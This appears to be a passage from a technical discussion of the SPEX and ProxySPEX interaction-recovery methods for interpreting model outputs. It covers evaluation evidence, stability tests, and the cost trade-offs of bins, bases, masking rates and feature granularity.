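*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applied SPEX to a model that generates proteins, with a budget of 100,000 and a maximum order of five. Each value was either the average or the maximum of 64 samples. Both versions had a high R² with relatively few coefficients, and most of the variance was at low orders. SPEX could not have reported anything above order five, but the high R² limits how much it can have missed.

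The average tended to reach a higher R² than the maximum with the same budget, and the paper suggests that the maximum may vary more. Random sampling could explain part of the gap. For normally distributed scores, the maximum of 64 samples has about three and a half times the standard deviation of their average. This random variation cannot be predicted from the mask, so it lowers R² even when the underlying function is sparse. Querying the same masks twice would separate it from the variation caused by the masks.

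*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* grades several interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. It rates SPEX "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on the other two. One unaddressed level covers whether explanations are stable when the input changes slightly and whether different readers understand them the same way. The other covers whether someone has acted on an explanation and confirmed the result in the real world.

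The paper rates iterative random forests highest. This older method for finding interactions in biological data refits its trees to resampled data and keeps only the interactions that recur. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested.

This evaluation is not independent, because Bin Yu co-wrote it as well as *SPEX*, *ProxySPEX* and the work on iterative random forests. That makes its criticism of SPEX more credible and its praise of iterative random forests less credible. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the language-model results or a test on deliberately dense functions.

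A simple stability test is to repeat the recovery with new random masks and compare the lists of recovered interactions. Two lists of 200 pairs drawn at random from the 130,816 pairs of 512 features would share 0.3 pairs on average, so even a moderate overlap is evidence of real structure. Erramilli recommends a stronger version in which the new masks come from a different design, chosen to separate terms that the original design confuses. This guards against errors that masks from the original design would reproduce every time.

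### Responses and their costs

More bins help with crowding and with a dense tail. For 128 features, increasing the bins from 256 to 1,024 raises the query count from 31,488 to 125,952, or 35 hours at one query per second without parallel runs. The increase also lowers the energy a coefficient needs for SPEX to accept it, from 1/60 to 1/240 of the tail's energy. If the tail carries half of the variance, at most 240 accepted terms can then make up the other half, up from 60 but still far too few for a spectrum of 10,000 equal terms.

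Switching to the AND basis helps when the model combines many features at once. For example, recovering ten ten-way ANDs took only 601 queries. However, the algorithms that are this efficient do not tolerate noise.

If the researcher has stored the logits or log-probabilities, changing the output scale only requires running the decoding again. It is best to choose the scale before looking at the interactions. Otherwise, a researcher could keep trying scales until an unwelcome interaction disappears.

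Lighter masking, which is possible with ProxySPEX but not with SPEX, makes large ANDs easier to detect. If each mask keeps 90% of the features, a ten-way AND is active in 35% of the masks, compared with 0.1% when each mask keeps half. However, redundancy takes more queries to find with lighter masking.

Coarser features have a similar effect. If the ten words of an AND are all in one sentence, masking whole sentences turns the AND into a single-feature effect that is active half the time, and its share of the variance rises by a factor of about 256. A text of 1,000 words might have 50 sentences, which form only 20,876 sets of up to three, few enough to include them all in a LASSO. If the features are 12 paragraphs, 4,096 queries give the exact spectrum. However, the explanation no longer shows which words matter, and masking sentences doesn't help if the ten words are in ten different sentences.

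The researcher can return to words afterwards by varying only those in the important sentences.

Residual correction repairs single-feature Shapley values but doesn't recover missing interactions. For interactions among many features, it can introduce more error than it removes.

If none of this works, the accurate conclusion is that no short explanation was found. That conclusion is more useful with numbers such as the R² of the best 200 terms, the number of masks and the correlation between outputs on slightly different masks. A low R² after 30,000 queries shows that the 200 terms explain that output poorly. It does not prove that no short formula exists, since the model may be sparse on another scale or in another basis.
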